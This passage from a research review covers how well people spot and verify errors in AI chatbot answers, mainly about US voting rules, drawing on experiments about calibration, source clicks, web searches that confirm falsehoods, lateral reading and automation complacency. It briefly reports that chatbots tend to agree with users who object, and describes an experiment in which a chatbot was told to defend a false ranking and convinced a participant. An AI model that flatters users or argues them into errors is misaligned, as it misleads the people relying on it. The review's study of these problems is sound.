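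The other measure, discrimination, depends only on which answers readers trusted more, so general optimism does not affect it. Steyvers and colleagues measured it as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own confidence scored about 0.75 to 0.78, while readers' confidence scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their errors, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

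In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. A typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest replies had about nine words and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest replies, a difference too small to mean much.

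Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence considerably. To find out whether this could help them, the researchers picked out the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In those cases, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. (Whether such signals work as a remedy is a separate question, taken up later.)

Participants who had multiple-choice questions also had to answer them, and the matched wording did not help them do this. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of them. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it with a correct one. A voter, by contrast, can look up a doubtful deadline.

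### How many wrong answers readers reject

Pak and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong answers from a simulated chatbot. They gave 30 hard multiple-choice questions to 196 students at a public university and a military academy, and 120 of the students had the chatbot's help. The chatbot gave wrong answers to nine questions, each matching one of the four options. After each question, the students briefly saw whether they had answered correctly, so they could learn that the chatbot made mistakes.

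Students got 39% of the questions right without the chatbot and 68% or 69% with it. A student who accepted every answer from the chatbot would have scored 70%, so the students gained nothing overall from judging its answers one by one.

With a chatbot that wrote in a neutral tone, students accepted about 91% of the right answers and 83% of the hallucinated ones. With a chatbot that used polite phrases such as "with respect", they accepted about 89% and 67%. These percentages are calculated from the published rates, which were 0.64 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones with the neutral chatbot. The published rates fit the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions, so they are converted here to shares of the 21 right answers and the nine wrong ones.

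An older experiment shows that a convincing but wrong explanation can make people's judgement worse. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to decide whether claims based on Wikipedia were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible. Participants who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time, and those who also read an explanation by GPT-3.5 were right 74% of the time. Their accuracy was 87% when the explanation was right but 35% when it was wrong. People who judged the claims with wrong explanations without seeing those explanations were right 49% of the time.

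Participants spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. When asked for their reasons, many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted from the retrieved passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted the explanation.

The results of the three experiments can be put on the *d′* scale introduced earlier, where zero means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A participant "rejected" the AI's answer if they gave a different one.

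| Experiment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Approximate *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pak and colleagues, neutral chatbot | 17% | 9% | 0.4 |
| Pak and colleagues, polite chatbot | 33% | 11% | 0.8 |
| Si and colleagues, explanation only | 35% | 13% | 0.7 |
| Steyvers and colleagues, default explanations | Not measured | Not measured | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The *d′* values are rough, since they come from group averages, and the last one is converted from the AUC. The questions also differed in difficulty. Even so, people did not reject much more than a third of the wrong answers in any of these experiments. They may reject fewer outside the laboratory, because Pak and colleagues asked students to rate the quality of every answer and their trust in the chatbot, a reminder to be critical that someone looking for a polling place doesn't get.

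The benefit of politeness may not last. Students with the polite chatbot reported more mental effort, and Pak and colleagues suggest that these students paid closer attention to its replies, but acknowledge that the tone may just have been unfamiliar. Some of the polite text was odd. The Hearst Castle hallucination ended with the remark that Fabbroni's role "warrants polite further inquiry", which is close to a suggestion that readers check the claim.

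People also find small errors harder to spot than large ones. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people rate the accuracy of correct answers, answers with a minor hallucination and answers with a major one. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 191 participants who saw no search results gave the correct answers an average of 3.98, the minor hallucinations 3.66 and the major ones 3.01, which is still about the middle of the scale. They were least sure of their ratings for the minor hallucinations. The questions excluded politics, but many errors about voting are similarly small, such as "business days" in place of "calendar days".

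### Which voting errors show on the page

Readers can spot some errors in voting answers just by reading them. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reports that in the 2024 test, Meta's Llama 2 said Californians could vote by text message through a service called "Vote by Text". No such service exists, and many readers would at least find the idea strange. In the June 2026 audit, de la Fuente and colleagues found 36 responses in which DeepSeek treated the current election cycle as 2025. A reader who notices the year can tell something is wrong.

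Readers can spot other errors only if they have some general knowledge. Muse Spark gave the date of Election Day as November 4, 2026, which is a Wednesday, but federal elections take place on a Tuesday. The Senate race that ChatGPT invented in Missouri might not fool a voter who remembers that the state elected senators in 2022 and 2024 and knows that senators serve six-year terms.

For many errors, though, general knowledge does not help. A reader cannot tell from the sentence "You have five business days to fix your signature" that Arizona now counts calendar days. The claim that a Minnesota absentee voter's witness must be a registered voter or a notary sounds like an ordinary legal requirement, and it used to be the law. An answer that names a candidate from the neighbouring congressional district also looks plausible, because that person is running for Congress. Schaul and Duncan also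 found a guide that listed a House candidate in Washington who was not on the ballot. A reader could discover this only by checking the ballot or an official list.

| Error in the answer | What a reader needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| Current election cycle given as 2025 | Attention to the year |
| Election Day on November 4, 2026 | A calendar, and the knowledge that federal elections are on Tuesdays |
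| A Senate race in a state that has none | Some memory of recent Senate elections |
| An old deadline for fixing a signature | The state's current rule |
| A candidate from the next district | The voter's own district, from a map or lookup tool |
| A missing form of accepted ID | The state's full list |

Omissions are especially hard to spot because the text contains no false statement to question. States United found that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for attorney general in 35.7% of its answers. A voter who had heard of a missing candidate might notice, but one using the list to find out who was running would not. In the June audit, some answers listed only some of the accepted forms of ID. A voter whose only ID was left out may conclude that she can't vote.

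Whether an error is easy to spot depends on the reader. A county election clerk would immediately spot the error in the Arizona deadline. Long-time voters who remember an old rule may believe an outdated answer and distrust a correct one. For example, a Minnesota voter who has always had a registered voter witness her ballot could reasonably doubt a chatbot's correct answer that any adult US citizen can be the witness.

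On the four questions that produced the most false answers, a reader would have had to look up the current law to find the typical mistakes, though De la Fuente and colleagues did not classify errors by how easy they were to spot. As models improve, claims as strange as "Vote by Text" will probably become rarer, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be hard to spot.

### Does knowing more help?

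Knowledge and experience with chatbots help in some cases, but less than one might expect. Nahar and colleagues found that people who enjoy analytical thinking gave lower ratings to major hallucinations. They did no better than others on minor ones, yet were more confident in all their ratings. Steyvers and colleagues compared participants who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% with those who rated it below 50%. With GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.60 for the group with higher ratings and 0.58 for the other, a difference that could easily be chance. Self-rated knowledge is an imperfect measure of real knowledge, and few participants were experts. But in a browser-tracking experiment covered in the next section, familiarity with a topic reduced accuracy.

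Having a chatbot may also distort people's view of what they know. In Pak and colleagues' experiment, students with a chatbot rated their knowledge of the quiz topics higher than students without one, although they gave each rating before seeing the chatbot's answer to that question. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a similar result from Fernandes and colleagues. People who solved law-school admission problems with a language model scored about three points higher than a comparison level, but overestimated their scores by about four points.

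General awareness of AI seems to affect how much people trust it more than how well they spot its errors. In Pak and colleagues' experiment, military cadets trusted the chatbot less than civilian students did, and the researchers suggest that the cadets' training had made them more aware of new technologies. But the cadets were not measurably better at telling right answers from hallucinated ones.

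The evidence is more encouraging when people know specifically where an AI system fails. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people read short descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI system tended to get wrong. They became better at catching its errors and deciding when to rely on it in three types of task. Koch also cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues. People who were more confident in their own abilities reported putting more effort into evaluating AI output, but this doesn't show that they evaluated it successfully.

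For voting, a description like Cabrera's might be a note that chatbots often give outdated deadlines for fixing a signature in Arizona. A voter who had read it still couldn't tell from the answer whether "five business days" was right, but she would know to look up the deadline.

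## How do people check AI answers in practice?

Surveys suggest that checking AI answers is fairly common but irregular. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which people said they checked chatbots' answers mostly by searching online, reading the chatbot's sources and seeing what other internet users had said. Their main reasons were to make sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%), but they did not check consistently or systematically. Ryser and colleagues cite a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and another by EY in which fewer than a third of users checked regularly.

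These surveys mostly count the people who check, but catching errors depends on how many answers they check. Suppose 60 people in 100 sometimes check, but each looks up only one answer in ten. A survey would find that 60% of people check AI answers, while a log of everyone's browsing would show that about 6% of answers were checked. People may also misremember their checking or exaggerate it. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that traces of behaviour, such as which sources people open and whether they revise their answers, may be more informative than reported confidence or satisfaction.

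People also rarely mention checks when they describe a particular search. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared people who looked for information with ChatGPT and with Google. In their written reflections, the ChatGPT users mentioned only seven checks. Four relied on what the person already knew, and three used another source, such as an official health website. In three more reflections, users said they intended to verify something but described no check.

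### Clicks on cited sources

For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults let researchers track their browsing for a month. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without one.

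Google said that Pew's study used "a flawed methodology" and an unrepresentative set of searches, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). The criticism seems partly fair, because Pew recreated the results pages some weeks after the original searches, and people may have seen different pages. Summaries also appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but only 8% of searches with one or two words. Someone who types a shop's name probably wants to open its website, while someone who types a question may only want the answer. The kind of search may therefore explain part of the difference in click rates, which were 8% with a summary and 15% without.

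The 1% figure does not depend on that comparison, but it is only an indirect measure of checking. Some people who ignored the links went to another site or searched again, and many searches are too trivial to be worth verifying.

People seldom click on sources even when their task is to judge whether an answer is accurate. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without telling them to look at the references. Hover and click rates were below 25% for every system. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. They were mostly very satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and these rates don't count students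 who read a link's title without moving the cursor over it.

Few people open the sources, and those who do may find a page that does not support the answer or a voter guide that another AI wrote. These problems weaken OpenAI's point to The Washington Post that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can judge them.

### Some people always check and others never do

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record the addresses of the pages people opened while deciding whether to believe a chatbot. They gave 199 online participants six multiple-choice trivia questions, such as which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot's answer, with links, appeared beside each question. For each participant, the chatbot answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly, in random order. Participants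 could ask the chatbot more questions, click a button to open a Google search, or use any other website or AI tool.

Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one non-AI page for every question and 63 never visited any. Only 54 did so for some questions but not others. To explain the pattern, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

log-odds of checking = baseline + measured influences + person effect + question effect

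People varied enormously in how inclined they were to check, while questions hardly differed in how much checking they prompted. By the model's estimates, someone one standard deviation more inclined to check than average would visit a non-AI page for more than 99% of questions, and someone one standard deviation less inclined would do so for less than 1%.

Participants were no more likely to visit such a page when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure, so little in the text would arouse suspicion. Real errors might be slightly easier to notice, but the reading experiments in the previous section suggest that most people would still miss them.

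If people check right and wrong answers equally often, the share of errors they catch is easy to work out. Leaving aside errors that they notice just by reading,

*k* = *c* × *s*

where *c* is the share of answers they check and *s* is the share of checks on wrong answers that reveal the error. If people check 10% of answers and 60% of those checks work, *k* is 6%. With an error rate of 10%, the undetected error rate is then 9.4%, hardly better than with no checking at all. Such an average can also hide a split like the one in the experiment. For people who never check, *c* is zero, so better official websites would not help them catch errors.

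### Trust, familiarity and the chatbot's links

Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor of whether people visited non-AI pages. People whose trust was one standard deviation higher, a little over one point on a seven-point scale, had about 15 times lower odds of visiting such a page. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the six questions. Some of the distrust may therefore be a result of checking, since someone who looked up the answers and found several of them wrong might well have reported less trust.

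People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to visit non-AI pages. But they rated the difficulty after answering, so a contradiction they had already found may have influenced the rating. They rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers but also more of its right ones, and were slightly less accurate overall.

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who said they knew the topic better were more likely to agree with it and less likely to choose the right answer. They did better than others when it was right. Average familiarity was only about two on a seven-point scale, so this is weak evidence about experts, but a voter who vaguely remembers a deadline may be in a similar position to these participants.

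Participants who knew more about AI, including terms such as "hallucination", did not check the chatbot's answers more than others did. But they chose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, perhaps because they were better at judging what they found.

The chatbot's tone also affected whether people accepted wrong answers. Half the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" They checked about as much as the others but agreed with wrong answers more often. In Pak and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, a polite chatbot made people reject more wrong answers, so the general effect of a friendly tone is unclear.

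Participants rarely followed the chatbot's links, which made up about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited (roughly 20 of 2,000 visits, calculated from the published averages). People who wanted to check an answer generally ran their own searches. This may have been sensible, because it avoids relying on the chatbot to choose the evidence, but the search button beside each question also made searching easy.

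When asked how they decided what to trust, 115 participants said they checked answers under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. About half as many participants visited non-AI pages for some questions but not others. Some of the 115 may have meant checking with other AI tools or the chatbot itself, but many people who described themselves as selective seem to have checked everything or nothing.

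These proportions may not hold outside the experiment. Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install a tracking extension, and those who stayed may have been unusual. The search button and the small reward for correct answers probably encouraged checking, but people had little personal reason to care about trivia questions. A Google results page also counted as a non-AI page, so some of the "checks" may have been glances at a few lines of text.

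### Why visiting more websites did not help

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate than those who visited fewer. This probably has more to do with the questions than with web search in general. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, dolphins passed the mirror test in 2001 and elephants in 2006, but the elephant study became more famous, and several websites list elephants as first. Someone who had read "elephants" in the chatbot's answer could easily find a page with the same answer.

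The researchers suspect that participants often settled for one source that matched the chatbot's answer, but they recorded only which pages people opened, not what the pages contained. The result is therefore a warning about searches where wrong answers are common. It does not show that checking a current election website would fail to correct a voter's mistake.

### A second AI as a check

People who consulted other AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, answered correctly more often. Yazan and colleagues conclude that asking another AI can be an alternative to web search, but their analysis also gives reasons for caution.

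Participants who generally used more AI pages were more accurate than those who used fewer. But the same participant was no more accurate on questions where they used more AI pages than usual. If the extra AI answers were correcting errors, participants should have done at least somewhat better on those questions. The difference between participants could simply mean that people who use several AI tools are better at this sort of quiz. When the chatbot's original answer was wrong, the benefit was too small to distinguish from chance. It was clear only when the chatbot had been right, probably because a second AI that agreed gave people the confidence to accept a correct answer.

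A second AI can also repeat the first one's mistake, and the June audit by de la Fuente and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often. On the four questions with the most false answers, about eight of the 12 answers were wrong. Suppose a voter has received one of those eight. If she picks another of the 12 answers at random, the chance that it is also wrong is 7 in 11, or 64%. If errors were scattered evenly over all questions, it would be about 15%, the audit's average for the two languages. (The calculation is rough, because the 12 answers include two from each model, one in English and one in Spanish.)

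A second AI answer is most likely to repeat a mistake when the law has changed. Disagreement between two chatbots is more informative than agreement because it shows that at least one of them is wrong, but the voter still needs another source to find out which.

### AI search compared with a list of links

Many people who use ordinary search find the right answer without deliberately checking anything, because they have to read the source pages to put an answer together. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars according to the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5, which put the answer together for them in prose without links.

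On the first four pairs of cars, the AI group and the search-engine group both chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the AI group took about half as long. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the AI tool often mixed up one car's cargo space with the seats up and its cargo space with the seats folded down. On that pair, 93% of the search-engine group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the AI group.

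Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked it a single question about the last pair of cars, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong answer and accepted it. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all chose correctly, but they received only accurate replies, so they had no errors to catch. Nobody who received a wrong reply asked again about that car or measurement. Afterwards, the AI group rated their results as no less reliable than the search-engine group did.

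In a second experiment, one group saw the AI's answers without any warning. Nineteen people in this group asked the AI to compare the two cars directly in both of the last two tasks. Its answer was right in the first of these tasks and wrong in the second, but only two of the 19 asked a meaningful follow-up question in either task.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and current chatbots usually provide links, which this tool did not. Relying on the AI also did people no harm when it was right. NIM's *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making* describes a larger experiment in which 1,503 Americans researched smartphones or theme parks with ChatGPT or Google. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, the ChatGPT users visited fewer outside websites but performed no worse.

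### Questioning the same chatbot

Some people who doubt a chatbot's answer ask the same chatbot to explain it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed this in an experiment with planted errors, reported in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They asked 77 people to rank the usefulness of survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. Participants could use a search engine as well as the chatbot. The trip information alone contained 20 planted errors, such as false admission prices.

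The researchers logged clicks, scrolling, typing and copying, grouped similar sequences, and compared these patterns with the amount of false information in people's work. In the trip task, the people who relied most on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left the text unedited. Those who relied on it less copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot.

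In the ranking task, nine of the heavy users paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. The researchers interpret this as doubt, and the questions that followed support that interpretation. In the moon scenario, where the chatbot had been told to defend a false ranking, one participant objected, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me."

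The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stick to its errors, so the experiment exaggerates how much chatbots do this. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot had no such instruction and could search the web again. People were slightly more accurate on questions where they sent it more messages than usual, so asking again may help a little. But real chatbots also tend to agree with users who object, so a voter who asks "Are you sure?" learns little from whether the answer changes. The time limit may also explain some of the behaviour that Liu and colleagues observed, since it left participants little chance to look elsewhere.

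### How a search can confirm an error

Searching the web can make people more likely to believe something false. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which people judged recent news articles that professional fact-checkers also rated. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search online raised their probability of believing a false or misleading article by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 19%.

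In the second experiment, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true" after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to "false". A third experiment repeated the test three to six months after the articles were published, giving fact-checkers time to respond, and found a similar effect.

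The fifth experiment recorded people's Google searches. When they used a false article's headline or web address as the query, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 21% for other queries. Searching for unusual wording leads to sites that use the same wording. One article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did.

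Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included many unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. People chose their own search terms, so this comparison does not prove that the results changed their minds. In most of the experiments, searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. It seems to have raised belief in general without making people much better at telling true from false.

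Voting rules differ from these news stories because an official page usually gives the correct deadline. But searching with the wording of an outdated answer can cause the same problem. A search for "five business days" will favour pages that contain those words, and for an Arizona signature deadline, those pages are likely to describe the old rule. A user who stops at the first one may get the wrong date even from an official source.

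The search may also produce another AI answer. Yazan and colleagues wanted their button to open results without an AI summary, so they first used a simple version of the search engine DuckDuckGo. When participants in a pilot left it for Google, the researchers switched to a Google view that shows only links. Most people who check a chatbot's answer in Google see the ordinary results page, which often includes an AI summary when the search is phrased as a question, according to Pew Research Center figures. If the summary repeats the chatbot's claim, the user may take it as independent confirmation.

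### What professional fact-checkers do

Professional fact-checkers use a method called lateral reading. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* explains that they leave an unfamiliar website almost immediately and open new browser tabs to find out what others know about it. They also practise "click restraint", which means looking over the search results before choosing one. Less experienced readers tend to stay on the page and judge it by its contents.

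*Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* divides checking online information into three tasks: examining who is behind it, examining the evidence, and comparing it with independent sources. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that lessons in ordinary classrooms improved students' ability to evaluate online information. But Swedish upper secondary students struggle with this kind of checking, especially those who think they are good at it. The lessons covered news and other online information, so it is uncertain whether they help people check AI answers. *Citizens Versus the Internet* points out that formal teaching is also slow and unlikely to reach older people, and recommends simple decision aids that people can turn into habits.

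Lateral reading has a different aim from the searching that misled people in Aslett and colleagues' experiments, although the two look similar. A fact-checker wants to know who published a claim and whether they are reliable, while someone who pastes a headline into Google is looking for more pages about the claim. To check an AI answer by lateral reading, a user finds out who sets the rule and looks for that office's own statement of it.

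For outdated answers, the voter also has to check the date, since an old county leaflet would pass a check of its origins alone.

### Two checks of one deadline

Suppose the Phoenix voter from the first section does doubt the chatbot when it tells her, on the Thursday after the election, that she has five business days to fix her signature. The search results in this example are invented, but the two deadlines are real.

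A voter checks a chatbot's answer by typing "Arizona ballot signature five business days" into Google. The summary at the top gives five business days, and the first link below it leads to a county page with the same rule. The page is about the 2022 election, but she is looking only for the number five and the word "business". Although she has compared the chatbot's answer with two other sources, one of them official, she still waits until Monday to call, a day too late.

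A better check starts without the chatbot's wording. She finds the website of her county recorder, the office that verifies signatures on mail ballots, and opens the page for the November 2026 general election. She looks for a calendar date rather than a number of days. The page lists Sunday, November 8, which conflicts with the Tuesday she had calculated from the chatbot's answer. She would also have noticed if the page were left over from 2022, because the date would have included the year, while "five business days" looks the same in any year.

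If she cannot find the date, she can call the county straight away and ask what the deadline is and how to confirm her signature. On Thursday, neither the real deadline nor the chatbot's has passed, so she can fix the problem without first working out which is right.

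## How accurate must AI answers be before people stop checking them?

No experiment has found a level of accuracy at which people in general stop checking. People check less as a system improves, but some still check nearly everything and others never check. Whether they check too little depends on how much a careful user would check in the same situation.

### What a careful user would do

Checking an answer takes time and effort. Call this cost *c*. Let *e* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *v* the chance that a check on a wrong answer reveals the error, and *L* the loss from acting on the error. A check saves *e* × *v* × *L* on average, so it is worth making when

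*c* < *e* × *v* × *L*

Dividing both sides by *vL* gives the error rate below which checking no longer pays:

*e*\* = *c* / (*vL*)

Here are some invented cases:

| Question and check | *c* | *v* | *L* | *e*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant's closing time, quick look at its website | $1 | 0.9 | $5 | 22% |
| Voting deadline, quick look at the county's website | $1 | 0.9 | $500 | 0.2% |
| The same, for a voter who would mind less | $1 | 0.9 | $50 | 2.2% |
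| The same voter, with a long wait on the phone | $10 | 0.9 | $50 | 22% |
| Voting deadline, asking a second chatbot | $1 | 0.36 | $500 | 0.6% |

The second chatbot's 0.36 is 1 minus 0.64, the earlier estimate of how often another AI answer would repeat the error on the questions with the most false answers.

At the 12% error rate that de la Fuente and colleagues found in English, a careful user would trust the chatbot about the restaurant but look up the deadline. If she valued her vote at $500, the error rate would have to fall more than fiftyfold before she could reasonably stop checking. A voter who put the loss at $50 and expected a long wait on the phone would not check even at 12%. Nobody can say which of them has the right figure for *L*, so accuracy alone doesn't determine when to check.

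Under the formula, the careful user checks every answer of that kind when the error rate is above *e*\* and none when it is below. Suppose answers about restaurants are wrong 25% of the time. She checks them all and misses a tenth of the errors, so her undetected error rate is 2.5%. Each answer costs her $1 for the check and an average of 12.5 cents for the errors she misses. If the error rate falls to 20%, she stops checking and her undetected error rate jumps to 20%. But her average cost per answer falls from about $1.13 to $1.00, because the $1 she saves on each check is more than the added cost of errors.

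The formula makes two assumptions that matter for voters. The first is that checking a right answer does no harm. If 2% of checks on right answers persuade a voter to abandon them, and each such mistake also costs $500, then at an AI error rate of 2%, checking saves $9.00 per answer but loses $9.80. A current official page should almost never mislead her, but an old leaflet or another chatbot could.

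The other assumption is that she knows *e*. By the rule of three, she would need about 1,350 right answers in a row to similar questions to be reasonably sure that the error rate was below the 0.2% threshold, and she would have to confirm each one. Even an accurate average error rate could mislead her about a question on which errors are more common, such as Arizona's signature deadline.

### Testing whether people weigh costs and benefits

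Engineers who model how people supervise machines have long assumed something similar. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, the chance that someone looks at a piece of information in these models depends on its expected value and how hard it is to get.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). In five studies with 731 participants, a simulated AI suggested which of four exits was the real one, and people accepted its suggestion or chose another. The AI was right 80% of the time. When it gave no explanation, people accepted its wrong suggestions more often in larger mazes, which took more effort to solve.

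The researchers then changed how hard it was to check a suggestion. Sometimes they highlighted the AI's route so that people could check whether it crossed a wall. People who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits in the largest mazes, but not in the smallest, which they could easily solve themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help even in the large mazes, probably because following them was almost as much work as solving the maze. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

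These results fit the formula, since people relied less on wrong suggestions when *c* was lower or more was at stake. But the AI's accuracy never changed, so the results don't show how people respond to a change in *e*. Vasconcelos and colleagues also inferred that people had checked from which exits they accepted. And unlike someone solving a maze, who can see everything needed to check the answer, a voter has to look up the deadline in another source.

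### Operators who stop watching

Much of the research on how accuracy affects vigilance comes from aviation and other work in which people supervise machines. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less because it has usually worked. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* adds that definitions generally require the monitoring to fall below some suitable rate and to cause failures. By that standard, someone who stops checking answers with a 20% error rate is not complacent if the answers give restaurant hours, but may be if they give voting deadlines.

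*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions that the system caught stayed at the same high or low level for some people and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

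After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system varied. A system that stays at the low level misses more malfunctions than one that alternates between low and high, so its operators had more reason to keep watching. The difference is therefore not explained by a threshold of average accuracy above which people stop checking.

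In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the system, and they were very good at noticing failures regardless of how reliable it was. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, because watching the gauges takes little effort when there is nothing else to do. Someone who asks a chatbot for a deadline while cooking dinner is more like the pilots who had other tasks. The comparison with AI answers is loose, however, because the pilots had the evidence on the same screen, while people reading a chatbot's reply don't usually have the county website in view.

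Later work shows the effect of reliability more clearly. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people caught more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reports complacency in both novices and experts and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

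People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that many misses came from hasty key presses.

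As targets became rarer in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed a larger share of them but fewer overall. Missed targets fell from 3.5% of all images to 1.6% and then to 0.3%. If people reading AI answers behaved in the same way, fewer errors would get through as errors became rarer, even though people would miss a larger share of them.

### What the 70% figure refers to

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined earlier experiments to find out when an imperfect automated aid is better than no aid. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, they found that aids can make people perform worse than they would alone once reliability falls below about 70% to 75%. This threshold is well known in automation research, but it does not show when people stop checking. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* warns that people may keep depending on an aid below that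 level, when they would do better to ignore it.

Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024) combined results from 22 articles on people who did two tasks at once with the help of an alarm system. They could follow the system's message, ignore it or check the evidence themselves. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the alarms' reliability, people checked about five percentage points fewer of them. When the system stayed silent to signal that all was well, checking fell by about nine points for every ten-point increase in reliability.

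People followed the system without checking more often than they checked once its reliability reached about 70% for alarms and 60% for silences. Schuler calls this a "choice threshold", but many people still checked above it and many did not check below it. The data on checking are also thin, coming from three articles for alarms and two for silences. Schuler fitted straight lines to them, which cannot show whether people suddenly stop checking at a certain reliability. Group averages would not show a sudden stop either if each person stopped at a different point.

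Small differences in accuracy can matter when a system is already very reliable. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which people followed about 25% fewer alarms without checking when the share of correct alarms fell from 90% to 70%. When the system gave no alarm, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 93% was enough to produce the same drop in how often people relied on it without checking. The researchers thought people were especially keen to avoid missing a real problem. If that carries over to AI answers, a five-point difference in accuracy could change how often people check.

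### Checking at ten levels of accuracy

Schuler also ran an experiment closer to this question, in which 125 university students played drone operators for 100 ten-second rounds. They could earn up to ten points for using a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross, and up to five for reporting whether any of four pictures contained a person. An automated aid sounded an alarm if it detected someone and otherwise indicated that there was no threat. To check the aid, students had to leave the joystick task and look at the pictures, which always showed whether a person was there. After each round, they learned whether their report had been right.

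Five groups of 25 used aids of different accuracy. Each aid's alarms and silences were not equally reliable, so this gives ten levels of reliability. The table shows what people did in the last 25 rounds. Its last column, calculated from Schuler's averages, is the error rate multiplied by the share of messages that people followed without checking.

| Aid's message | Right | Checked | Followed unchecked | Wrong and followed unchecked |
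|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18% | 59% | 6% | 5% |
| Alarm | 33% | 54% | 18% | 12% |
| Alarm | 46% | 65% | 29% | 16% |
| Alarm | 57% | 40% | 53% | 23% |
| Alarm | 67% | 44% | 54% | 18% |
| Silence | 75% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
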